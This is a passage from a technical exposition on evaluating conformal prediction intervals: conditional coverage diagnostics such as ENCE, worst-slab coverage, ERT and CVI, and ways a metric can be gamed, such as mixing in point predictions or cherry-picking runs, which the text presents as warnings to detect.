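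Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, analyse a similar case, where the level of Gaussian noise changes when the input crosses zero. They also find that the shortest intervals with 90% average coverage differ from both the equal intervals and the conditionally correct ones. Their method minimises average length subject to coverage constraints on groups that the user specifies. If the user specifies the easy and hard cases as groups, extra misses in one can no longer be offset by fewer in the other, and the second row of the table gives the best solution. Any group that the user leaves out can still have more than its share of the misses.

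### A random spread on the identity line

A forecast's calibration curve can lie exactly on the identity line even if its stated uncertainty is unrelated to its actual errors. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) prove this with an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. Let the true value y follow a standard Gaussian distribution. For each case, the model draws z from a standard Gaussian, independently of y, and predicts a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped, with extremely heavy tails) centred on zero with scale |z|. The PIT value of y depends only on the ratio y/|z|. Because y and z are independent standard Gaussians, this ratio follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

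The 90% interval in this example runs from −6.31|z| to 6.31|z|. In the 8% of cases where |z| is below 0.1, it extends less than 0.63 on either side of zero and covers less than half of the outcomes. Wider intervals in other cases cover more than 90%, which brings the average to 90%. Levi and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution for simplicity and note that a version with Gaussian forecasts also exists.

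They tested the same idea on 50,000 simulated cases, with inputs x drawn evenly between 0.1 and 1 and true values drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation both equal x. They trained a network to make the point predictions but drew each stated standard deviation at random between 1 and 10. They then applied Kuleshov and colleagues' isotonic recalibration, using 6,000 separate cases. The calibration curve moved almost exactly onto the identity line, but the stated standard deviations remained uncorrelated with the real ones. The curve will move this way for any forecast, because isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing curve and so can always match the stated probabilities to the observed shares on average.

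As an alternative, Levi and colleagues propose the comparison by predicted standard deviation σ that Dai and colleagues also describe. In each of several equal-sized bins, they compute the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ², and the root mean squared error (RMSE). In a calibrated model the two agree in every bin. The expected normalised calibration error summarises the gaps:

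ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

This check detected the random standard deviations in the simulation, but it can't detect a model that gives every case the same σ. In the example of easy and hard cases, a σ of 2.24 for every input matches the overall RMSE, so the ENCE is zero. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the σ values divided by their mean. It is 0 for the constant model and 0.5 for a model that correctly assigns σ values of 1 and 3. A high coefficient alone is weak evidence that the σ values are accurate, because the random draws between 1 and 10 have a coefficient of 0.47.

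ENCE also tests only the size of the errors, not the shape of their distribution. The heavy-tailed model whose 50% intervals covered 58% of outcomes has the correct standard deviation, so its ENCE is zero. Counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals in each bin, instead of comparing RMV and RMSE, would test the intervals themselves.

Recalibration works much better when the predicted uncertainty is already informative. Levi and colleagues trained a network to locate objects such as cars in photographs and to predict a standard deviation for each of the four numbers that define an object's bounding box. On road scenes from a different dataset, ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4% for the four outputs. Multiplying each output's standard deviations by a single constant, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced ENCE to between 4.7% and 8.4%. Isotonic recalibration gave 3.9% to 12.6%. Levi and colleagues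 therefore object more to the average curve as a test than to the recalibration method that Kuleshov and colleagues derived from it.

### Calibration paired with sharpness

Average calibration is only one requirement for a good forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed choosing the forecast that maximises sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so it doesn't depend on the outcomes. The 90% intervals in the Cauchy example are much less sharp than they could be, with an average half-length of 5.04 when a constant interval of ±1.64 has the same coverage. Random variation in length never helps when errors are most common near zero, because each extra unit of length adds less coverage than the last.

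*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) points out that forecasts with uniform PIT values can differ greatly in spread, and suggests adding a proper scoring rule. Reporting both measures answers most of the objection by Levi and colleagues.

Choosing the sharpest intervals among those with correct average coverage can favour the wrong ones. In the example of easy and hard cases, this rule selects the third row of the table over the second. Checking average calibration at every level doesn't prevent this. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) constructs forecasters that are calibrated on average and have lower entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) than an ideal forecaster who states the true distribution.

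In a simple example, an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 every day. A forecaster puts the median at 0.75 on odd days and 0.25 on even days, and spreads half of the probability evenly between 0 and the median and the other half evenly between the median and 1. The outcome falls below the stated 25% quantile on 37.5% of odd days and 12.5% of even days, which averages 25%. The errors cancel at every other quantile too, so the quantile curve follows the identity line. The forecasts also have lower entropy than the true distribution, even though the stated median is wrong every day.

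Autocalibration, a stronger form of calibration, removes the problem. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, among all cases that receive the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves that for autocalibrated forecasts, maximising sharpness is equivalent to minimising the expected loss.

For single intervals, this means that 90% of the cases given the same interval should fall inside it. The shortest set of intervals in the table fails this test, because its short intervals cover 96% of their cases and its long ones 84%. The equal intervals pass because every case receives the same interval, but they are longer on average than the correct ones. They are the right choice for someone who can't tell easy cases from hard ones. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) explains that calibrated forecasts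 of different sharpness differ only in the information behind them.

### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any data distribution and any sample size. No useful method can do the same for conditional coverage when inputs are continuous. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that if a procedure has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every data distribution, then whenever no single input value has positive probability, its interval at any input x must contain any given value y with probability at least 1 − α.

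For any input x and value y, we can change the data distribution only in a tiny neighbourhood of x so that outcomes there always equal y. If the neighbourhood is small enough, a sample of n cases almost certainly contains none from it, so the procedure receives the same data and outputs the same interval. But the guarantee also applies to the changed distribution, so the interval at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, this holds for every value, however implausible.

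The expected length is then infinite at almost every input whose individual probability is zero, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), which credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). A procedure that outputs the whole real line 90% of the time and an empty interval otherwise meets the condition exactly.

The result assumes that the guarantee must hold for every distribution at a finite sample size, and that inputs practically never repeat. If the input is a category such as the day of the week, the user can calibrate each category separately, and the rank argument holds within each one. This takes a lot of data because each category needs nine calibration cases of its own to get a finite 90% interval and far more to get a precise one. A user who assumes that the error distribution changes smoothly with the inputs can also approach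 conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. Without categories or such an assumption, the user can only measure how far conditional coverage is from the nominal level.

### Coverage by group, by length, in slabs and over time

The most common check divides the test cases into groups and computes the coverage of each. Evaluators then report the average absolute gap from 1 − α (the coverage gap) or the coverage of the worst group. The groups can be meaningful categories, such as age bands, or clusters of similar inputs. The check detects a failure only if the groups separate cases with different coverage. In the example above, grouping the cases by a feature unrelated to the noise level gives 90% coverage in every group.

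Small groups also produce false alarms. If 20 groups have 50 test cases each and true coverage is 90% in all of them, the lowest measured coverage in any group is about 81% on average. Grouping test cases by their true value is also misleading, because the most extreme outcomes fall outside even perfect intervals. Sacha Braun and colleagues point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that a group of such outcomes can have zero coverage even when conditional coverage is exactly right.

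Grouping intervals by length doesn't require choosing features. It reveals uneven coverage in the set with the shortest intervals in the table, where the shorter ones cover 96% and the longer ones 84%. It can't detect problems when all intervals have the same length, because they fall into one group. Measures of the statistical dependence between hits and interval length have the same limit.

A slab is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two bounds. The worst-slab method draws many sets of weights at random and reports the lowest coverage among all the resulting slabs that contain at least a given share of the test cases, often 10%. It can find coverage failures without anyone choosing in advance which groups of inputs to check.

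The minimum coverage over thousands of slabs is too low even for perfect intervals, because some slabs contain extra misses by chance. Braun and colleagues found in simulations that this bias grows with the number of features. An evaluator can find the right reference value by shuffling the hits and misses at random among the test cases and recomputing the measure, because shuffled hits can't depend on the inputs. Zhou and colleagues also tried finding the worst slab on one part of the data and measuring its coverage on another. This removes the bias, but the values often came out close to the nominal level, and they suspected that the method was missing real failures.

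Zhou and colleagues compared conformal methods on nine real datasets at a 90% target, and reported the version of worst-slab coverage that is biased downward. On a dataset of medical spending with 139 features, intervals of equal length covered 90.2% of cases on average but only 44% in the worst slab. Intervals from normalised scores had the same average coverage, covered 80% in the worst slab, and were a third shorter. Estimating the difficulty of each case well can therefore both shorten intervals and improve conditional coverage.

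Coverage can also vary with time. Zhou and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals with equal-length 90% intervals. Coverage averaged 89.6%, but it fell below 60% at rush hour on warm days and exceeded 90% at night. Quantile regression with conformal calibration removed most of the rush-hour shortfall.

Plotting coverage over a rolling window of recent cases can reveal drift. If a forecaster's 90% intervals cover 98% of outcomes in the first half of the year and 82% in the second, the average is still 90%. When true coverage is 90%, coverage measured over one week of hourly data has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points if hits are independent, and more if misses come in runs. An 8-point drop would therefore be visible within a week or two, but a 2-point drop would not.

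Misses can also fall mostly on one side of the interval, as with the temperature forecasts that were always too low. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026) note in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* that skewed errors cause the same problem for symmetric intervals. Setting a separate threshold for each side guarantees the coverage of each, though the intervals may become longer. Allain et al.'s method learns from the data how much asymmetry to allow.

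### Excess risk of the target coverage

Braun and colleagues test conditional coverage by trying to predict which intervals will miss, rather than by using fixed groups. If conditional coverage is correct, the inputs contain no information about which intervals will miss, and the best forecast of the probability that an interval contains the true value is 1 − α for every case. If a classifier (a model that predicts categories or their probabilities) does better than this constant, conditional coverage fails. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the size of the improvement.

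1. Build the interval for each test case and record Z = 1 for a hit and Z = 0 for a miss.
2. Divide the test cases into five folds.
3. For each fold, train a classifier on the other four to predict the probability h(x) of a hit from the inputs.
4. Compute the average loss of the constant 1 − α and of the classifier on the held-out fold, subtract the second from the first, and average over the folds.

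With the squared loss (h − Z)², a case whose true conditional coverage is p has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (p − h)². The first term is the same for both forecasts and cancels, so

expected ERT = average of (p − (1 − α))² − average of (p − h)².

The first average is the mean squared deviation of conditional coverage from its target, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is never negative, so an imperfect classifier can only make the expected ERT smaller than this deviation. The folds are needed because a classifier scored on its own training cases could score better than the constant by memorising which cases the intervals missed.

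Braun and colleagues recommend a version for the mean absolute deviation. Each test case contributes Z − (1 − α) if the classifier predicts a coverage above 1 − α, and (1 − α) − Z if it predicts less. The classifier only needs to place each case on the correct side of the target, which is easier than estimating its exact coverage. In the example of easy and hard cases, this version would give 10 percentage points for the equal intervals, 6 for the shortest and 0 for the correct ones. If the classifier put a tenth of the cases on the wrong side, the result for the equal intervals would drop from 10 to 8.

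The bound holds for the expected value, and a single estimate can exceed it or be negative by chance. At a 90% target, each case's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the estimate from m test cases has a standard deviation of about 0.3/√m, or 0.8 percentage points for 1,500 cases.

Braun and colleagues compared ERT with older measures on simulated data with eight features, only the first of which affects the size of the errors. They built equal-length 90% intervals from 3,000 calibration cases and ideal intervals from the true quantiles, then tested both on 1,500 cases. The true mean absolute deviation was 0.098 for the equal-length intervals and 0 for the ideal ones.

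| Measure | Equal intervals | Ideal intervals | Value if conditional coverage is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERT, absolute | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| ERT, squared | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Coverage of the worst cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.90 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of hits with interval length | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0 |

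The absolute ERT recovered 93% of the true deviation. The cluster measures barely distinguished the two sets of intervals, because clusters of cases that are similar across eight features mix different values of the one feature that matters. Worst-slab coverage was lower for the equal intervals, but it was also low enough to suggest a serious failure in the ideal ones, and this was still true in a separate test with 50,000 test cases.

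A weak classifier gives a weak bound. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues divided each estimate by the largest that any classifier reached on the same dataset. For the absolute version, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69%, close to the best result of 73%, from a neural network pretrained on many tables. Prediction by cluster, which the coverage gap uses, averaged 34%. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

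They then compared conformal methods on 12 datasets, half of them with several outputs. ERT needs no change for boxes, since a box either contains all the true values or doesn't. Methods that keep volume small often had worse conditional coverage. On bank8FM, which has one output, a method that minimises length (MVCS) gave intervals 22% shorter than those from normalised scores, but its ERT was 5.9 percentage points against 1.4. Among the methods for several outputs, one of the best for conditional coverage also had some of the largest regions. Equal-length intervals could be both longer and have worse conditional coverage. On Miami house prices, they were 13% longer than the normalised ones and had an ERT of 8.4 points against 3.3.

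ERT detects only failures that depend on the features given to the classifier. In the Cauchy example, each interval's length comes from a random draw that isn't among the inputs, so coverage is 90% at every input and the expected ERT is zero. Adding the interval length to the classifier's features would let ERT detect the failure.

### The Conditional Validity Index

Zhou and colleagues propose a similar measure. They also train a classifier to predict hits, and then adjust its output by isotonic regression so that its probabilities match observed frequencies. The Conditional Validity Index (CVI) is the average distance of these estimates η(x) from the target:

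CVI = average of |η(x) − (1 − α)| over the evaluation cases.

CVI uses the classifier's estimates directly, while ERT checks them against held-out hits, so errors in the estimates tend to raise CVI and lower ERT. If conditional coverage is perfect but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, CVI is about 2.4 points and the expected ERT is zero. A positive CVI therefore doesn't prove a failure, and CVI is more useful for ranking methods on the same data.

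Zhou and colleagues tested CVI on four simulated problems where they could calculate the true conditional coverage of nine methods. The CVI rankings of the methods agreed well with rankings by true conditional coverage, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.90. On the nonlinear problem, the ranking was much worse when CVI used logistic regression, which was too simple a classifier for the task. The researchers recommend at least 400 evaluation cases.

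CVI splits into an undercoverage part and an overcoverage part. When average coverage equals the target, the two parts are equal because the shortfalls and excesses cancel. For the equal intervals in the example, each is 5 points. Zhou and colleagues also report how many cases fall short and by how much on average, which distinguishes faults with the same undercoverage part. An undercoverage part of 5 points could mean that half of the cases are 10 points short or that a tenth are 50 points short. Their profile curve plots the estimated coverage of all cases from lowest to highest, and it is a flat line at 1 − α when conditional coverage is perfect.

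On the bicycle data, quantile regression ranked first on CVI, normalised scores second and equal lengths last. A method that gives more weight to calibration cases near the test input had the shortest intervals, 18% shorter than those from quantile regression, at the same average coverage of 89.8%. However, its worst-slab coverage was 72%, compared with 78% for quantile regression.

Both measures average over all inputs, so they can miss a severe failure in a small group. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition and their 90% intervals cover only 40% of outcomes, while everyone else's cover slightly more than 90%. The mean absolute deviation is then only 1 percentage point, about the size of the sampling error of ERT with 1,500 test cases. An evaluator who knows which patients have the condition can detect the failure much more easily by counting how many of their intervals contain the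 true value. About 15 of the 1,500 patients would have the condition, and about six of their intervals would contain the true value instead of the expected 13 or 14.

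## When shorter intervals are not better

A method can also shorten its average interval by deliberately giving useless intervals to some cases. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, give the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5 years. Alice tells every patient to expect 0 to 4 years. Bob picks 75% of his patients at random and tells them 0 to 5 years, and he tells the other 25% that they will recover immediately. Both doctors are right for 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 80%). Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's 4 years, so Bob appears to do better because he has the same coverage with shorter intervals. But a quarter of his patients get a worthless interval, and a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

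The same procedure works with any method that can build intervals at any level.

1. Choose a mixing probability p between 1 − α and 1.
2. For each new case, with probability 1 − p, output only the point prediction, which is an interval of zero length.
3. Otherwise, output the method's interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p.

If a random fraction 1 − p of cases get a single point and the rest get intervals with coverage (1 − α)/p, overall coverage is at least p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α. With a 90% target and p = 0.95, a random 5% of cases get a single point and the rest get 94.7% intervals. Min and colleagues call this the Prejudicial Trick and present it as a warning.

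Pinson and Tastu (2014) had used the same idea against the coverage width-based criterion in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends. The ideal 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, a length of 0.966. A forecaster who gives the full range 90% of the time and a single value otherwise also has 90% coverage, but with an average length of 0.9. Since neither forecaster undercovers, the criterion reduces to the average length and gives a better score to the forecaster who conveys no information.

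### When mixing shortens the average

Let G(u) be a method's average length at level u. The trick's average length is p·G((1 − α)/p), which is shorter than G(1 − α) if, at the higher level u = (1 − α)/p,

G(u)/u < G(1 − α)/(1 − α).

Length per unit of coverage must therefore decrease somewhere above the target level. With a 90% target and p = 0.95, the 94.7% interval must be less than 5.3% longer than the 90% interval.

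Gaussian errors don't meet this condition. Their 94.7% interval is 17.8% longer than their 90% interval, so the trick makes the average 11.9% longer. Min and colleagues prove that the trick fails for Gaussian errors at every level and every p. For intervals of constant length, it fails whenever larger errors are always less common than smaller ones, because each extra point of coverage then adds more length than the last.

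The trick can work when errors close to zero are rare, for example when a model predicts the midpoint between two likely outcomes. Min and colleagues simulated this case with noise that clustered around two values, one on either side of zero. With p = 0.96, the trick shortened 90% intervals by 1.2% and 80% intervals by 2.9%.

### Ten datasets with added bias

Min and colleagues then tested the trick on ten real datasets with a 90% target and p = 0.95, averaging over five random seeds. They added a constant bias to simulate a model that doesn't fit the data. The main text describes adding it to the labels, while the appendix describes adding it to the network's output, but either way it shifts every error by the same amount. The trick gave shorter intervals on nine of the ten datasets, with coverage within one percentage point of the ordinary intervals. The table shows six of them.

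| Dataset | Added bias | Ordinary length | Length with the trick | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test scores (STAR) | 5 | 10.14 | 9.63 | −5.0% |
| Concrete strength | 5 | 10.32 | 9.87 | −4.4% |
| Bicycle rentals | 10 | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| Protein structure | 10 | 21.13 | 20.44 | −3.3% |
| Medical spending (MEPS-19) | 20 | 42.34 | 41.92 | −1.0% |
| Facebook comments (facebook-2) | 10 | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |

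Nearly all of the interval length comes from the added bias. The bias makes almost every error about as large as itself, so an interval centred on the prediction has to be slightly more than twice as long as the bias. On the test scores, removing the bias would shorten the intervals from 10.14 to roughly 0.2, if the remaining errors are about Gaussian, while the trick only shortens them to 9.63. A bias this large is also easy to find, because the errors all fall on one side of zero, which the quantile curve would show.

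The savings are small because the higher-level interval is at least as long as the ordinary one, so, apart from chance variation, the trick can't save more than the share of single points, which is 5% here. With four times the bias and p = 0.96, the trick saved between 3.2% and 4.2% on each of the ten datasets, close to its cap of 4%.

Min and colleagues needed only one realistic case to show that a method with equal coverage and shorter intervals isn't necessarily better. Their results don't show that the trick would help a well-fitted model, or that any published method owes its short intervals to something similar. The effect doesn't require intervals of exactly zero length, because the average interval was still shorter on all ten datasets when they replaced the single points with very short intervals.

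### Why coverage checks miss the trick

Average coverage is correct by construction. The trick shows up in the calibration curve only if p is the same at every level. With p fixed at 0.95, the curve follows the identity line up to the 95% level and is flat from there, because 5% of cases get a single point at every level. The 99% intervals therefore cover only 95% of outcomes, but an evaluator who stops at the 95% level would see nothing wrong. A developer can also remove the cap by raising p with the level, for example by setting it halfway between the level and 100%. Then p is 0.95 at the 90% level and 0.995 at the 99% level, and the whole curve follows the identity line.

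Checking conditional coverage doesn't detect the trick either, because the random draw doesn't depend on the inputs. Coverage at an input x is p times the coverage of the higher-level interval there, so if the original method has exact conditional coverage, the trick preserves it.

If the original method has uneven coverage, the trick can even make it look fairer. In the earlier example, intervals of equal length covered about 100% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. With p = 0.95, the trick changes this to 95% and 85%, which halves the mean deviation from the target. (It also lengthens the intervals in that example, because the errors are mostly small.) Min and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where 12 of the 15 reported group coverage figures rose. For people with high blood pressure in one of the medical spending datasets, coverage rose from 75.5% to 81.8%.

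*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* had already used this kind of mixing to study a weaker form of conditional coverage, required only for groups that contain at least a share δ of cases. Someone who wants 90% coverage in every group of at least 10% of cases can give everyone 99% intervals, or mix intervals at even higher levels with empty sets. The paper proves that no method that guarantees this coverage for all distributions can do essentially better on average length.

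Grouping the test cases by interval length reveals the trick, because single points cover practically nothing and the other intervals cover 94.7%. A classifier that predicts hits from the inputs alone would give an expected ERT (the excess risk measure from the previous section) of zero, but with interval length as an extra feature, the absolute version would be 9 percentage points. The median length also helps, because most cases get the longer interval, so the trick raises the median while lowering the mean.

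### A worked case with the interval score

Min and colleagues give an example where the trick works. Errors are symmetric and their absolute size S satisfies P(S ≤ r) = r² for r between 0 and 1, so large errors are more common than small ones. The interval at level u extends √u to each side, so its length is 2√u. At 90% coverage, the ordinary interval has length 2√0.9 = 1.897. With p = 0.95, the trick's average length is 0.95 × 2√(0.9/0.95) = 1.849, which is 2.5% shorter.

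The interval score adds a penalty of 2/α = 20 times the distance by which an interval misses the true value. An interval that is a single point misses by the whole error, which averages 2/3 here, so its average penalty is 13.3. Since 5% of cases get a single point, these penalties add 0.67 to the average score.

| | Ordinary intervals | With the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average length | 1.897 | 1.849 |
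| Average penalty | 0.052 | 0.680 |
| Interval score | 1.949 | 2.529 |

The trick worsens the score of constant-length intervals whatever the error distribution, because the ordinary 90% length has the lowest expected score and the trick mixes two other lengths. On the test scores in the table above, the score would rise from about 10.2 to about 14.6, even though the intervals are 5% shorter. Pinson and Tastu recommend proper scores for this reason. In their example, the ideal interval scores 0.98 and the uninformative mixture scores 1.65.

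A fixed penalty for each miss would not prevent the trick, because both methods miss equally often. Such penalties cause a related problem in the theory of confidence intervals. Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, discusses a 1993 result by Casella, Hwang and Robert for the mean of a Gaussian with unknown variance. If the loss is the interval's length plus a fixed penalty for missing, the best rule paradoxically shrinks the interval to a point when the data are widely spread, because a useful interval would add more to the loss than the penalty. Kabaila shows that a simple change to the loss restores the usual interval.

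When some intervals are infinite, *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes the interval score only over the finite ones and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Without that share, readers couldn't tell whether a method had shortened its finite intervals by making others infinite. A method that gives 10% of cases an infinite interval needs only 88.9% coverage on the rest to reach 90% overall. With Gaussian errors, its finite intervals would be 3% shorter than 90% intervals, and they could be shorter still if the hardest cases got the infinite ones.

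### Interval stability

Min and colleagues propose a measure of the randomness itself, called interval stability. For each input, an evaluator runs the algorithm many times with the same calibration data and computes the variance of the interval's length, then averages this variance over the inputs. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable intervals. For the trick, it equals

p(1 − p) × average of L²,

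where L is the length of the higher-level interval. In the worked case this is 0.18.

On the ten datasets, ordinary split conformal intervals had a value of 0 and the trick had values between 0.58 and 1.26. These values are hard to reconcile with the reported lengths. On the test scores, for example, the formula gives about 4.9 from the reported lengths, but the reported value is 1.14. The measure is in squared units of the outcome, so its values aren't comparable across datasets. Dividing by the squared average length would make them comparable. For the trick with constant-length intervals, the result is (1 − p)/p, or 0.053 for p = 0.95.

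A method can have a value above zero without using such a trick. Min and colleagues also measured intervals with normalised scores, and for every run they retrained the model that estimates each case's difficulty. Neural networks start from random weights and see the data in random order, so each run gives slightly different difficulty estimates and therefore different interval lengths. The values ranged from 0.01 to 1.41, and on two datasets they were higher than the trick's. These intervals vary because the difficulty estimates are imprecise, but each trained model always gives the same input the same interval.

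A value of zero means only that repeated runs give each input an interval of the same length. Min and colleagues describe it as a pass on this one test. Equal-length intervals that cover 80% of hard cases get a zero, and so would intervals that keep their length but move at random.

A developer can also bring the trick's own value to zero by replacing the random draw with a number computed from the digits of the input. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) legitimately uses a similar device to break ties between scores consistently. In the trick, it would give the same 5% of patients a useless interval every time. No classifier could realistically learn from the inputs which patients these are, so measures of conditional coverage would probably miss the problem too, but the interval score would still detect it.

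Interval stability also holds the calibration data fixed, so it leaves out a source of variation that affects every split conformal method. Papamichalis and colleagues note that two analysts who calibrate the same model on separate data will never get the same threshold if the scores are continuous. Merging several random splits reduces this variation. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that builds an interval at level 1 − α/2 from each split and keeps the values that more than half of the intervals contain. In its experiments, coverage and length varied noticeably less than with a single split.

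### Choosing the best of several random runs

If a method's interval lengths vary between runs, a researcher can run it several times and report the shortest result. If the average lengths from ten training runs have a standard deviation of 3%, the shortest will be about 4.6% below the mean, nearly as much as the trick shortened them at best. Min and colleagues call this cherry-picking and note that it shortens intervals without using any information about the task. Reporting the average and spread over all runs avoids the problem.

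They add that average coverage stays valid, but this depends on how the researcher chooses the interval. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, warn that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee. For example, if a user reran the trick ten times for each case and kept the shortest interval, 40% of cases would end up with a single point, and coverage would fall from 90% to 57%.

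Redrawing the calibration data and keeping the shortest intervals has a similar but milder effect. For a fixed model and score, the shortest intervals come from the lowest threshold, which also has the lowest true coverage. By the formula of Papamichalis and colleagues, choosing the shortest of M calibrations lowers coverage on average by about as many standard deviations as the expected maximum of M standard Gaussian draws, which is 1.87 for M = 20. At that M, a 90% interval would have true coverage of about 88% with 1,000 calibration cases and about 84% with 100.

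Their remedy is to round each threshold up to a shared grid fixed in advance. Separate calibrations then usually give the same threshold, so there is little to choose from. If any two calibrations disagree with probability at most 1%, the probability that 20 of them do not all agree is at most 19%. Rounding up preserves the coverage guarantee but lengthens the intervals slightly.

Researchers can choose between models and keep the coverage guarantee by using separate data for the choice. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) proposes splitting the data into three parts, one to train the candidate models, one to pick the model with the shortest intervals, and one to recompute the threshold. The guarantee holds because the last part played no role in the choice. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) notes that this leaves fewer cases for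 both choosing and calibrating, although with enough data and some smoothness conditions the resulting intervals are close to the shortest available.

Picking the method with the shortest intervals among those that pass a coverage check is not safe, because "failure to reject infeasibility is not evidence of feasibility" (*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, 2026). Suppose an evaluator rejects a 90% method if 171 or fewer of 200 test cases fall inside its intervals. A method with true coverage of 86% passes this check more than half the time, and it tends to have shorter intervals because it covers less. The paper's method instead keeps a set of all the methods that could still be the most efficient among those with adequate coverage, and updates it as data arrive.
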